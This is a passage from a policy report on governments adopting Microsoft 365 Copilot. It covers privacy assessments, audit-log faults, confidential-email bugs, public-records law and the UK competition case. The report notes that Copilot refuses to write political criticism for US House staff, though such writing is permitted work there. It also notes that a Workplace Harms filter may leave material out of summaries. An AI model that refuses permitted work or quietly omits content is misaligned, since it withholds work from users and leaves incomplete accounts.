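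Much of the dispute concerned required service data, which Microsoft's *Required service data* defines as data the company needs to provide a function, such as inserting an image into a slide, and to keep it secure and working. Copilot generates such data too. The category is hard for a customer to challenge because only Microsoft knows in detail what data its service needs.

### Four high risks and Microsoft's reply

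On 18 December 2024 SLM Rijk told government bodies that they could not yet use Copilot lawfully. SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024) attributes the four high risks it identifies mainly to Microsoft's lack of openness about how it processed personal data. The assessment team had suggested solutions, but Microsoft had made no concrete commitments. SURF advised its members against using Copilot for the time being. SLM Rijk let existing pilots continue if they were small, well supervised and not aimed at processing personal data.

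Customers had to do some of the work themselves. SLM Rijk told agencies to train their staff and put their file permissions in order. IBD's *Notitie DPIA MS Copilot* (2025), a note for municipalities, also advises them to limit the storage of prompts and answers, because it was unclear how long Microsoft kept them.

Microsoft then sent SLM Rijk a letter of commitments with a deadline of 4 April 2025. Belghmidi published the letter in *Microsoft commitments to M365 Copilot DPIA*. The table compares the commitments with the ratings in SURF's September 2025 update.

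| Problem rated high in 2024 | Microsoft's commitment | Rating in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People could not make proper use of their right to see their data | Look for a better format and supply a reading guide | Low |
| Customers knew too little about required service data | List more detailed categories, purposes and retention times | Low |
| Microsoft kept diagnostic data too long | Delete it after 18 months, except for security or legal reasons | Medium |
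| Copilot produced inaccurate or incomplete statements about people | Discuss an industry standard and look into ways for customers to test accuracy | Medium |

Microsoft made a definite promise about how long it would keep data, but on accuracy it promised mostly to talk and investigate. SLM Rijk had asked for specific data on accuracy, and Microsoft offered "insights" into its privacy principles, with the level of detail to be settled later. Microsoft can set a retention limit by policy, but no vendor can make a language model stop inventing things by a certain date. Microsoft could still have promised to publish measured error rates.

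The letter also stated Microsoft's understanding that SLM Rijk would amend the assessment to show that the concerns "have been addressed". An assessor who negotiates with a vendor can come under pressure to give credit for promises the vendor has not yet kept. The assessors did not give in completely, since they lowered two of the four ratings only to medium.

Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) calls the 18-month retention period excessive. Microsoft pseudonymises this data by replacing names with codes, but someone might still identify a person from enough detailed records. PPC Land reports that a customer can in theory shorten the period by deleting a user's account or leaving Microsoft 365. Neither option is practical for an official who still needs email.

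Microsoft promised changes to the screen that would add "friction" and encourage users to check the accuracy of what Copilot writes. The details were confidential, and Microsoft had not released the changes when SURF published its update.

SURF no longer advised members to avoid Copilot and instead told them to consider limited use. Even the low ratings depended on members taking precautions, such as blocking Copilot's access to the Bing search engine and monitoring the quality of its output. SURF also asked for copies of all complaints about inaccurate personal data. These could give it evidence from many institutions, which a single university would struggle to collect.

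### A filter that customers cannot adjust

The assessors came closest to examining the assistant's general behaviour when they looked at its filters. One, the Workplace Harms filter, is meant to stop the model from evaluating employees based on workplace messages. Microsoft says it developed the filter in dialogue with works councils, which represent employees.

Employees have good reason to want such a filter. But if a manager asks Copilot to summarise a complaint, the filter might leave out the part that explains what the employee did. The summary would then be incomplete personal data, which falls under data-protection law. When SURF published its update, Microsoft had described the filter's purpose in four sentences, and customers could not disable or adjust it. It was unclear whether Microsoft would still publish the definitions and severity scales it had promised.

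The assessment gave Dutch institutions grounds to ask for an explanation of the filter and some control over it. They still lacked that control in September 2025, which was one reason the risk stayed at medium.

### What has happened since

SLM Rijk and SURF completed another reassessment in May 2026 and again found two medium risks, accuracy and the 18-month retention period. *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026) presents this as confirmation that public bodies can use Copilot responsibly. Microsoft says it needs the retention period to keep its services secure and working. On accuracy, it argues that Copilot supports users and does not make decisions for them, so they should check what it writes.

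Microsoft also points out that Copilot is the only AI product in the Netherlands with a full assessment of this kind, so the review that first held Copilot back has become a reason to choose it. An assessor with ten staff cannot examine every assistant quickly, and when members set the priorities, the products they already use are likely to come first. A safer rival could lose business because nobody has assessed it yet. The assessors do look at other vendors. In July 2026, SLM Rijk cleared Google's cloud platform for central government, according to Techzine's *Google Cloud krijgt DPIA-goedkeuring en mag in publieke sector gebruikt worden* (2026).

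The University of Twente relied on the Copilot assessment when it planned a pilot for 250 staff in September 2026. Its head of information security, Henk Swaters, said that many employees were already using AI and that providing a safe tool was better than holding them back (Kuipers, 2026, *Eerste UT'ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI*). The university has licences with several suppliers and does not regard Copilot as its final choice. It had also built its own model, but expanding it to everyone would have cost too much.

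The IT director of Rotterdam University of Applied Sciences told van Gameren (2026), in *Ik vraag dit voor een vriend*, that the university first offered Copilot because it was part of its Microsoft 365 package. UWV, the Dutch employee benefits agency, replaced an assistant from the French company Mistral with Microsoft's Copilot Chat for a pilot in May 2026. Dutch IT Channel's *UWV test Microsoft AI* reports that the responsible minister acknowledged the risk of lock-in. He told parliament that the pilot excluded personal data and that continuing it after an evaluation at the end of 2026 would require an explicit decision.

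Even if Microsoft 365 passes a privacy review, a public body may have other reasons not to use it. In July 2026 the Dutch tax authority halted its move to Microsoft 365 in the public cloud after criticism that the plan would not produce a workable, secure or future-proof workplace (Monterie, 2026, *Belastingdienst stopt uitrol Microsoft 365 in de publieke cloud*).

An assessment also goes out of date when Microsoft changes the product. A new Copilot setting, flex routing, lets Microsoft process European customers' requests outside the EU when its computers are busy. Administrators can forbid this, according to TechRadar's *This new Microsoft 365 Copilot feature could throw your GDPR compliance into question*. An agency that copied the recommended settings in 2025 would have had to notice this one as well.

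### The case against the European Commission

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) regulates how EU institutions use personal data, under a law much like the GDPR. In 2020 it warned them that their licence agreement gave Microsoft too much freedom to decide how it processed their data and to change the terms. In May 2021 it opened an investigation into whether the Commission had followed its recommendations, according to the EDPS's *European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 infringes data protection law*. The investigation came after Schrems II, a 2020 judgment in which the EU's highest court struck down the main arrangement for sending personal data to American companies.

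In its decision of 8 March 2024, the EDPS (2024) examined data transfers abroad, unauthorised disclosures, and the purposes for which Microsoft could use data. It found that the Commission's contract did not specify clearly enough which types of personal data Microsoft could collect or why. The Commission was at fault because it was the controller, even though Microsoft had designed the software and written many of the terms.

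The EDPS ordered the Commission to correct the infringements by 9 December 2024. By the same date, the Commission had to stop Microsoft 365 data from going to Microsoft and its subcontractors in countries outside the EU, except those whose data protection the EU had formally accepted as adequate. ITPro's *European Commission falls foul of data protection regulations over Microsoft 365 use* wrongly describes this as a halt to all data flows outside the EU. The nine-month deadline was a concession to lock-in, since the EDPS did not want to stop the Commission from doing its work.

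The Commission and Microsoft both challenged the decision in court, according to Digital Watch's *EU reviews Microsoft 365 data compliance*. Meanwhile, they changed the arrangements. The Commission submitted a compliance report three days before the deadline, and its officials then met regularly with EDPS staff to explain it, according to the EDPS's closing letter (2025). On 3 July 2025 the Commission wrote again about further measures, some of which it and Microsoft had scheduled but not yet carried out. The EDPS closed the case in a letter of 11 July and announced the closure on 28 July in *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance* (2025).

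By then the Commission had specified the types of data and the purposes for using them, according to Ísland.is's *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance* (2025). MLex's *Microsoft 365 data protection breaches remedied, EU privacy watchdog closes probe* (2025) adds that the contractual and technical changes included new limits on international transfers. In *Proceedings closed*, Hessel considers the decisive factor to be Microsoft's EU Data Boundary, its commitment to store and process European customers' data within Europe.

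Critics thought the regulator had accepted too little. PPC Land's *Microsoft gets EU hall pass despite admitting it can't protect European data* cites sworn testimony given a month before the closing letter by Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs. He said he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without French approval. Microsoft remains subject to American law even if a contract requires it to resist or report an American demand for data. The EDPS found only that the Commission had remedied the infringements identified in 2024. It did not certify Microsoft 365 for every customer, and its investigation had begun before Copilot existed.

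### Who else gained

Other EU institutions buy Microsoft's software under the agreement that the Commission negotiates, so the improved terms can help them too. National governments are not part of that agreement, but Microsoft offers the EU Data Boundary to its European business and public customers.

The Dutch Copilot review also helped customers outside the Netherlands. Microsoft applied the 18-month limit across its Microsoft 365 applications, and SURF said that all users benefited from the privacy improvements. In *Microsoft Update*, De Ranitz makes the same point about Microsoft's commercial customers. An Australian or British department could therefore benefit from a negotiation it took no part in.

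Other governments still have to do their own assessments. Denmark's central government produced a 245-page assessment of Copilot, Økonomistyrelsen og Statens It's *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), and revised it within three months. Some repetition is unavoidable because each government sets up Copilot differently, but much of the technical investigation must overlap. SURF has proposed closer cooperation with foreign partners, starting with regular updates during an assessment and going as far as fully joint assessments.

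### What data-protection law leaves out

Suppose Copilot tells a minister that a named official approved a grant when the official had rejected it. Data-protection law covers this mistake because it is an inaccurate statement about a person. If Copilot gets the size of the grant wrong, or gives a one-sided summary of the arguments for the scheme, data-protection law usually does not apply, even though the same weakness in the model may have caused all three mistakes. A privacy review also would not normally detect an update that made Copilot worse at drafting or more likely to refuse a legitimate question.

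Alongside the privacy assessment, SLM Rijk began a Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment, a Dutch method for examining how an algorithm might affect rights such as equal treatment. The law did not require this for Copilot, but the team wanted experience with the method. It suspended the work because the method was poorly suited to a general-purpose assistant, and said it would look for guidance from the Commission and the national regulator.

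Such an assessment is difficult for Copilot because it needs a specific use to examine. An assessor can ask how an algorithm that ranks benefit claims might treat disabled people unfairly. But officials might use Copilot to rank claims in one office and rewrite the canteen menu in another, so its effects depend on what each official asks it to do. The assessors could have examined a few common uses, but they would have learned little about the rest.

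### What model suppliers must disclose under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires suppliers of general-purpose models to give information about those models to companies that build them into their own products. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026. Suppliers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duty began.

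The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limits in enough detail for the other company to meet its own legal duties. It includes the acceptable use policy, the model's architecture and number of parameters, the form and maximum size of its inputs, and the type and origin of its training data. Suppliers must keep it up to date but may protect trade secrets. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, a supplier should normally answer a request for further information within 14 days.

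For Copilot, OpenAI owes this documentation to Microsoft. A ministry that only uses Copilot has no right to it under this provision, though it can read the summary of training content that suppliers must publish. It could ask for a contract term requiring Microsoft to pass on the parts that affect its work, such as known limitations. Microsoft could no longer say that it couldn't get this information from its supplier, but it could still call it confidential.

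The Act's rules on high-risk uses, which take effect later, could treat the ministry as a provider if it turned a general assistant into a system for deciding who may receive benefits. The ministry would then be responsible for testing and documentation. Microsoft would have to help with information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses beforehand. If it had, the ministry could lack the documents it needed to carry out its duties as provider.

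### Would a suite vendor accept the EU's model clauses?

Public buyers who want more than the Act gives them can use the EU's model contractual clauses for AI. A group of procurement experts, supported by the Commission, published the current edition in March 2025, building on contract terms that the city of Amsterdam had written. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other AI. The full version covers risk management, training data, documentation, logs, human oversight and accuracy. It also gives the buyer a right to audits and to help in explaining individual results. The clauses are voluntary, and a buyer attaches them to its main contract, which still has to cover matters such as payment and liability.

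The clauses work best when a city orders a system for a specific purpose, such as detecting parking fraud. The supplier knows what the system is for, so the two sides can agree on how accurate it must be and which data to test it on. Microsoft sells the same Copilot to thousands of organisations and does not know what each will use it for. It would have good reason to reject a clause promising a certain accuracy in "the intended use" if the buyer had not defined that use.

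Larger buyers also have more bargaining power. If meeting a new transparency clause cost Microsoft $2 million, that would be more than half of the $3.6 million a year that an agency with 10,000 users would pay for Copilot at the American list price. It would be less than 2 percent of the $108 million a year that the Dutch government would pay at the same price for all 300,000 of its workstations. The government would never buy that many licences at once, but the difference helps explain why Microsoft negotiates with SLM Rijk and would probably send a single town council its standard terms.

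The Dutch negotiators could also tell Microsoft that its customers might break the law by using Copilot, and they could threaten to advise the whole public sector to wait. That threat was believable because Copilot was a separate purchase. A buyer that asks for the lighter model clauses has no comparable legal argument, since nothing obliges it to use them.

A single public body is therefore unlikely to get the full set of terms accepted for a standard suite. It has a better chance with terms that Microsoft can meet once for all customers, such as clearer documentation, notice of model changes and published test results. Audits by each customer or accuracy guarantees for each office would be much harder to obtain. A central buyer such as SLM Rijk could ask for the easier terms before it next advises ministries to expand their use of Copilot, starting with the definitions behind the Workplace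 Harms filter.

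## Audit logs, public records and Copilot's reported faults

The Dutch assessors intercepted Copilot's network traffic and questioned Microsoft for months, but most agencies have to rely on the records Microsoft gives them. These records clearly show what an official did with Copilot but reveal much less about why it answered as it did. In 2025 a security researcher also found that some entries were missing.

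### What an agency can look up

Copilot runs on the vendor's servers, and each use creates an entry in the customer's audit log. Microsoft says this requires no setup if auditing is switched on, and CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026) notes that auditing is on by default for business customers. Each entry records the user, the time, the program, and the files or emails Copilot drew on. It also records each item's sensitivity label, a tag such as "Confidential" that controls how staff and software may handle the item.

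The log entry contains only ID numbers for the prompt and the answer. The text goes into the user's mailbox, where authorised staff can search it with eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for collecting evidence in legal cases. A compliance dashboard can also display the text, but only to people with a special viewing role (Microsoft). That restriction makes sense because a prompt can be as private as an email.

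| Information | What the agency can see | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| User, time and program | All of it, in the audit log | Up to 180 days, or 365 with an E5 licence |
| Files and emails consulted | Names, locations and labels, in the log | Same as above |
| Text of prompts and answers | All of it, through the user's mailbox | As long as the agency's retention policy provides |
| Model | Name, version and supplier, in the log | Same as the log |
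| Microsoft's instructions to the model | No log field, only a general public description of Copilot | Not applicable |
| Filter decisions | Blocks under the agency's own policies and suspected attacks | Same as the log |
| Test results | None in the log | Not applicable |

The retention periods come from Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026). G5 is the government counterpart of E5, so an American agency that stayed on G3 would presumably lose its audit log entries after six months.

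A British department can check whether Claude processed its spreadsheets by looking for Anthropic's name in the log's model field, instead of trusting that it found every relevant setting. But the log doesn't record where the processing happened. It records the user's region, which could be London even if the request went to a data centre in Virginia.

The effects of filters are harder to trace. The log records when one of the agency's own policies stopped Copilot from opening a file, and it flags suspected attempts to manipulate the model. But Microsoft lists no field for actions by its built-in filters, such as the Workplace Harms filter that the Dutch assessors examined. If a summary omits half of a complaint, an investigator can't tell from the log whether a filter removed that half or the model left it out.

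Microsoft has closed some gaps in the audit log. Until March 2024, the log did not show which recording Copilot had used to answer questions about a meeting, according to Microsoft's *AccessedResources field populated in Purview for Meeting Copilot Interactions* (2024). Other gaps may remain. According to a Microsoft training page, the log does not identify the user's device, and auditing does not work for Copilot in Teams when transcripts are off.

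Google's customers search Gemini conversations through Vault, Google's archiving service, not through users' mailboxes. Google always supplies the model, but customers would still need to know which version.

### Auditing use and auditing the model

Suppose a minister's briefing contains a false unemployment figure. The log shows who used Copilot, which files it read and which model answered. The mailbox holds the exact prompt and answer. If the agency has set up a retention label to do so, it also keeps a copy of each file as it was when Copilot read it. With that copy, an investigator can find out whether the error first appeared in the file, in Copilot's answer or in the official's final draft.

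Reviewing logs is a way to audit how staff use Copilot. Auditing the model means finding out how it behaves across many prompts, including ones that no official has tried. A tester might give Copilot the same benefit claim 200 times under different names and compare the answers. Logs can't replace this testing because they cover only what staff happened to ask. An agency needs the kind of testing right that GSA put in its contract clause.

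Reading a sample of real answers falls in between. At the rate of use in the Department for Business and Trade's pilot, 10,000 users would perform about 11,400 Copilot actions a day, far too many to read. But a reviewer could check 400 answers a month in 20 hours, at three minutes each. If 5 percent of Copilot's answers were wrong, the sample would give an estimate within about two percentage points. It would also show a jump to 12 percent after an update, although the cause might be that staff had started asking harder questions.

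### The missing log entries

On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, a researcher at the security company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot sometimes read a file and reported its contents without the audit log showing its use of the file. He told Microsoft at once. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* gives his account of what followed. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, though Microsoft's reporting site still listed the company as trying to reproduce the fault. On 2 August Microsoft told Korman that a full fix would come on 17 August and that he could publish from 18 August.

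Korman found that a user could cause the fault deliberately, but he had first come across it by accident, so he thought that any organisation that had used Copilot before 18 August probably had an incomplete log. That is plausible, but nobody has published a count of the missing entries. Korman also learned that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had reported the same problem about a year earlier.

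Microsoft rated the fault "important", one step below "critical", and did not list it in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It first told Korman that it lists faults only when customers must act to protect themselves, whereas Copilot would update automatically. It then said that the fault was not critical. Korman conceded that the second reason matched Microsoft's policy, though he disagreed with the policy. On 14 August Microsoft told him that it had no plans to tell customers, and heise online's *AI assistant* also reports that Microsoft informed neither customers nor the public.

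Microsoft's reasoning works for a fault that ends once the vendor repairs it, but this repair did not restore the missing log entries. An agency that had used its log in June to clear an employee of reading a confidential file would have had reason to check again, but only if it knew about the fault. It could then have searched the employee's mailbox for prompts and answers about the file, if it had kept them.

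A second logging fault affected agents built in Copilot Studio. Datadog Security Labs found that from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, the log missed four types of action by administrators, including changes to how users signed in to an agent and who could use it. Microsoft fixed this by 5 October, but Datadog later found that two of the four types were again not being logged consistently.

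An agency can check its log without Microsoft's help. Each month, a tester could ask Copilot about 50 files and compare the log with a handwritten list. If Copilot were failing to record 5 percent of requests, the test would have a 92 percent chance of catching at least one missing entry. If it were failing to record 1 percent, the chance would fall to about 40 percent, so a rare fault would take several months to find. Korman discovered the missing entries in much the same way, while generating log entries to test a product his company was developing.

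### The confidential emails

An agency can label an email "Confidential" and set a policy to stop Copilot from processing it. In early 2026, an error let Copilot Chat summarise some of these emails anyway. The error affected the Sent and Drafts folders but not inboxes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. But sent replies often include the message they answer, so the summaries could have covered incoming emails too.

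Customers first noticed the error on 21 January, and Microsoft began releasing a fix in stages on 10 February, according to Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization*. Microsoft issued a service alert and was contacting affected customers while it tested the fix. DIGIT reported that Microsoft blamed a programming error and later said it had deployed an update worldwide for enterprise customers. Emails may have been at risk before 20 February, according to CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails*. It is unclear when the error began or how many organisations it affected.

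The reports describe Copilot summarising emails in a user's own folders, which that user could already read, although some headlines made this sound like a leak to strangers. CPO Magazine reports that Microsoft called the error a "non-issue". That is too dismissive, because an agency might have used the label to keep legal advice out of any AI system, and the control it had configured did not work.

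Customers were better placed here than in the logging case, because Microsoft told at least some of them about the fault and the log should show which labelled emails Copilot had read. An agency that kept its logs for 180 days had until about 20 July to look up what happened on 21 January.

### Why the US House banned Copilot and then bought it

In March 2024 the US House of Representatives banned its staff from using Copilot. The House's Office of Cybersecurity had found a risk of "leaking House data to non-House approved cloud services", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). The House removed Copilot from its Windows computers and blocked it. The ban covered the commercial version, and officials said they would evaluate a government version when Microsoft released one.

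Speaker Mike Johnson announced the reversal on 17 September 2025. The House would run a one-year pilot of Microsoft 365 Copilot with up to 6,000 licences, under "heightened legal and data protections" (Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025)). Neither Axios nor FedScoop's *House staffers will have access to Microsoft Copilot this fall* described those protections. Technical staff had been testing the product since June, and the House had spent more than two years reviewing AI tools, including a trial of ChatGPT in dozens of offices. Johnson's office was also discussing the $1 prices that AI companies were offering the government.

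The rules for staff are clearer. Staff may not enter constituents' information into a chatbot, make deepfakes, use AI for personnel decisions or let it finalise legislation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). An office that wants Copilot is also supposed to have a written AI policy. By August 2026, about half the licences were in use and the House had extended the deal.

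Copilot also refuses to write anything for House staff that "criticizes or condemns political parties", politicians or political groups, although such criticism is a large part of a congressional press office's work. The Inquirer describes this as a built-in guardrail but does not report whether the House asked for it. Staff who want to attack the other party can use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, which the House also allows, so the refusal probably sends some of the most politically sensitive prompts to other companies.

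The audit log would let House officials check whether staff follow some of their rules, for example by searching it to see whether Copilot had opened a file of constituents' cases. But enforcement relies mostly on staff reporting colleagues or themselves, and nobody the newspaper asked knew of either chamber disciplining a staff member for breaking such rules. Sensitivity labels, which would make such searches easier, had not reached production testing by June 2026, according to the House Chief Administrative Officer's *Semiannual Report* (2026).

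Staff may also not know the rules well enough to follow them. In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson (2026) of the nonprofit POPVOX Foundation told a House subcommittee that staff in every training session she had given were unsure what the House permitted. Microsoft delivered the House's own Copilot training, and the House's AI centre had no dedicated staff or budget. Wilson asked Congress to pay for its support agencies to compare at least two platforms before committing to one. She told FedScoop that neither chamber publishes a list of approved tools or its criteria for approving them.

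### The European Parliament turns off built-in AI

In February 2026 the European Parliament, by contrast, disabled AI features on the work devices of members and staff. Its technical support desk said in an email that some features sent data off the device for tasks the device could have done itself. The Parliament was still assessing how much data reached the suppliers and considered it "safer to keep such features disabled" until it knew, according to Politico's *EU Parliament blocks AI tools over cyber, privacy fears*.

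The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026) mentions writing assistants among the functions the Parliament disabled. The Parliament would not tell Politico which features it had turned off, so the measure should not be called a ban on Copilot. Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* describes the measure as temporary. Seven months earlier, the EU's data-protection regulator had closed its case on the Commission's use of Microsoft 365. The two decisions are compatible because the regulator had reviewed a particular contract, while the Parliament was responding to features that kept appearing on its devices.

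Other governments have limited what staff may put into an assistant instead of turning it off. The Government of Canada's *Microsoft Copilot for Work (Web Browser Chat Based Application) Policy Implementation Notice* allows only unclassified information in the browser-based assistant that came with the government's existing Microsoft licence.

### Are prompts public records?

Freedom-of-information laws generally cover recorded information whatever its form. Britain's Act applies to information "recorded in any form" that a public authority holds, or that someone else holds on its behalf. A Copilot prompt and its answer in an official's mailbox fit that definition, even though the mailbox is on Microsoft's computers. An authority may still withhold either one under the usual exemptions, such as those for policy advice and personal data.

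In the best-known British example, which involved a public chatbot, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology released Peter Kyle's ChatGPT prompts and the chatbot's answers in March 2025, after a request from *New Scientist*. Kyle was then technology secretary. Because the release was the department's own decision, not a ruling by a court or the regulator, it does not bind other authorities. But it would be hard to argue that the same questions would be exempt merely because a minister had put them to Copilot.

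Freedom-of-information law gives people access to what an authority holds, while archives law governs what it has to keep. The US Federal Records Act covers recorded information regardless of form, so a federal official's prompt can be a record. But the National Archives lets agencies delete short-lived and intermediate records they no longer need, and many prompts, such as a request to tidy up a paragraph, would probably qualify. A summary of 4,000 consultation responses that a minister relied on has much more lasting value than that kind of request.

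An agency's settings can determine which records of Copilot use still exist when someone requests them. Suppose an agency deletes prompts after 90 days and a journalist requests them on day 100. The text is gone, but the audit log still shows that an official used Copilot and which files it read. An agency might also turn off Teams transcripts to avoid creating a record of every remark, but it would then lose the audit entries for Copilot in those meetings too.

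Public records requests can also show how an agency manages its AI. Someone asked New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation (2025) for its approved AI tools, its policies, its number of paid licences, and its completed risk and privacy assessments. The ministry granted the request in part. It named five products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT, and released its AI policy.

None of this helps with the US Congress, which is exempt from the federal Freedom of Information Act. In the summer of 2026 the public learned that one House office had used Claude to summarise an amendment, but only because an aide had pasted the chatbot's answer, including its time stamp, into the public record.

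### The UK transparency standard

Britain also requires central government to publish information about some AI without waiting for a request. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, departments describe their algorithmic tools in public records, and have published at least 125 records. The duty applies only to tools that have "a significant influence" on decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public, according to the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025).

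Most office use of Copilot falls outside that scope. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) gives the example of a program that sends internal diary invitations, which would probably not need a record. It also explains that the use matters more than the technology. Software that turns handwriting into text needs no record when used in an archive, but might need one when used on application forms, where a misreading could affect the result. By the same logic, a department that used Copilot to summarise evidence for benefit decisions should publish a record, even if it publishes none for its press office's use of Copilot.

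This is a reasonable way to avoid hundreds of records about meeting notes. It is less suited to a general assistant, whose use can change from one prompt to the next. Departments also depend on the supplier for technical details. The guidance encourages them to ask for these details and explain why they matter, but gives them no right to the information.

British bodies have published information about Copilot outside the standard. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data-protection and freedom-of-information law, has a public notice on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The uses it lists include summarising emails, drafting presentations and analysing responses to public consultations. The last of these is closest to the standard's scope, because consultations can influence policy. NHS England tells patients in its guidance on Microsoft 365 Copilot that the systems holding their health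 records do not run on Microsoft 365, but that Copilot may use information about patients in office files.

Data-protection assessments go into much more detail. The Information Commissioner's Office's own draft for Copilot, *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (Yacomine, 2024), runs to 169 pages. Microsoft (2025) supplies a template of about 50 pages for bodies that can't produce an assessment on that scale. The template saves a small council a lot of work, but the council then starts from the vendor's description of its own product. The Government of Western Australia's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Guidance for WA Government Entities* (2025) includes a template that the government adapted for its own agencies, and it covers the free Copilot Chat as well as the paid version.

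### Better records than a public chatbot?

Supporters of embedded AI can fairly reply that officials will use chatbots anyway, and that Copilot at least leaves a record their employer can search. At HMRC, Britain's tax authority, one argument for Copilot over free tools was that "our data remains securely within our tenant", meaning HMRC's own area of Microsoft's cloud (Computer Weekly).

One House aide put years of text messages and all his phone contacts into a personal Claude account to track his dealings with reporters, The Philadelphia Inquirer found. If he left, his office would have no log of what he had uploaded and no mailbox to search. If he had done the same work in Copilot, the House could have preserved the conversations and seen which files the assistant used. Even with the faults of 2025, Copilot's incomplete logs would have been much better than having none.

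Comparing Copilot with personal accounts overstates its advantage, because an agency can also buy a business version of ChatGPT or Claude and manage staff accounts centrally. It is fairer to compare Copilot's records with the ones that product would provide. Copilot's main advantage is that its entries sit in the same system as the agency's email and file records, so an investigator can trace an official's work from a document to a prompt to a sent message.

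Microsoft's pricing adds to that advantage. Copilot auditing is included in the standard service, but a customer that wants Microsoft's log to cover another company's AI application has to turn on pay-as-you-go billing and pay by the number of records (Microsoft). Microsoft keeps those entries for 180 days. Storing another company's records does cost money. An agency could use the rival's own logs instead, but its investigators would then have to search two systems. An agency comparing assistants should therefore include the cost of auditing each one, and ask rival suppliers whether they can export logs in a format its existing tools can read.

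## The UK competition case on Microsoft's business software

An agency that uses a rival's assistant with Microsoft 365 may have to pay Microsoft extra to let the assistant read the agency's files and to log what the assistant does. Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), may soon be able to change such terms. On 16 October 2026 it proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, and it has until 13 February 2027 to decide.

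### What strategic market status allows

In a traditional competition case, a regulator has to show that a company has already broken the law. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can instead designate a technology company that is powerful enough and then write rules for it without accusing it of wrongdoing.

The CMA's *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026), published to invite comments at the start of the case, sets out the legal tests for this status. The activity must be digital and linked to the UK, and the company's turnover must exceed a threshold. The company must also have substantial and entrenched market power, which the CMA judges by looking at least five years ahead, and a position of strategic significance. That position can come from the company's size, the number of businesses that use its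 service, its ability to extend its power into other activities, or its influence over how other businesses behave.

Designation lets the CMA write conduct requirements, which govern how the company behaves in the designated activity, but it imposes no rules by itself. Each requirement must serve one of three purposes: fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. The CMA must first consult the public and consider whether the requirement would be effective and proportionate, but it does not have to find that the company has harmed anyone. It can also make a "pro-competition intervention", but only after a further investigation finds an adverse effect on competition.

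The CMA's power to act without proof of harm is useful in a new market, because rival assistants might disappear from British offices while it waited for proof. But the CMA could also forbid a useful integration because of a wrong prediction. The proportionality test is the main safeguard against that.

Google and Apple received the status in October 2025, according to Reuters' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip* (2026). In June 2026, eight months after the designation, the CMA ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of its search engine's AI features and to be more open about how it ranks results. At the same pace, the CMA would impose its first rules on Microsoft in about October 2027.

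### From cloud services to office software

The case grew out of a dispute about cloud computing. Amazon and Google complained to the CMA in 2023 about how Microsoft licensed its software for use on their clouds (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*). Amazon and Microsoft each receive 30 to 40 percent of British spending on cloud infrastructure (Computing, *UK watchdog launches Microsoft business software investigation*).

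A CMA inquiry that ended in July 2025 found that Microsoft and Amazon both had significant market power. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* names two kinds of obstacle for customers. The first was that fees for moving data out and poor technical compatibility made it hard to switch clouds or use several at once. The second was Microsoft's licensing of its business software. Suppose a council needs Microsoft's database program, and the licence costs £100 on Microsoft's own cloud but £130 on Amazon's. Amazon then has to be £30 cheaper on everything else to win the council's business, even if its cloud is just as good. American auditors heard similar complaints from federal agencies.

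According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the inquiry provisionally found that Microsoft was able to shut out rival clouds, had an incentive to do so, and had harmed competition through its licensing. It proposed that the CMA give priority to investigating Microsoft's market status.

On 31 March 2026 the CMA announced an investigation of Microsoft's business software but declined, for now, to open similar ones into Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud infrastructure. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026) suggests that the decision on cloud services would add to doubts about whether the regulator was using its new powers enough. Microsoft and Amazon had offered voluntary changes instead. Microsoft's *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* (2026) describes changes to data transfer fees, switching and compatibility for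 Azure's British customers.

Voluntary changes can come much faster than formal rules, and the CMA can still use its powers if they fall short. But in October it said that further action could improve choice in cloud services (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026). In November it asked cloud developers for more evidence, including on the software that checks users' identities and permissions. The CMA could also accept voluntary commitments on Copilot, so the office software case may again raise the question of whether voluntary changes are enough.

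The CMA opened its case on Microsoft's business software on 14 May 2026. In the first round of comments, twenty-five organisations supported giving Microsoft strategic market status (SMS), according to Adshead's *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses* (2026). The CMA closed its consultation on the proposed decision on 13 November and published the responses on 2 December, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026).

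### How strong Microsoft's position is

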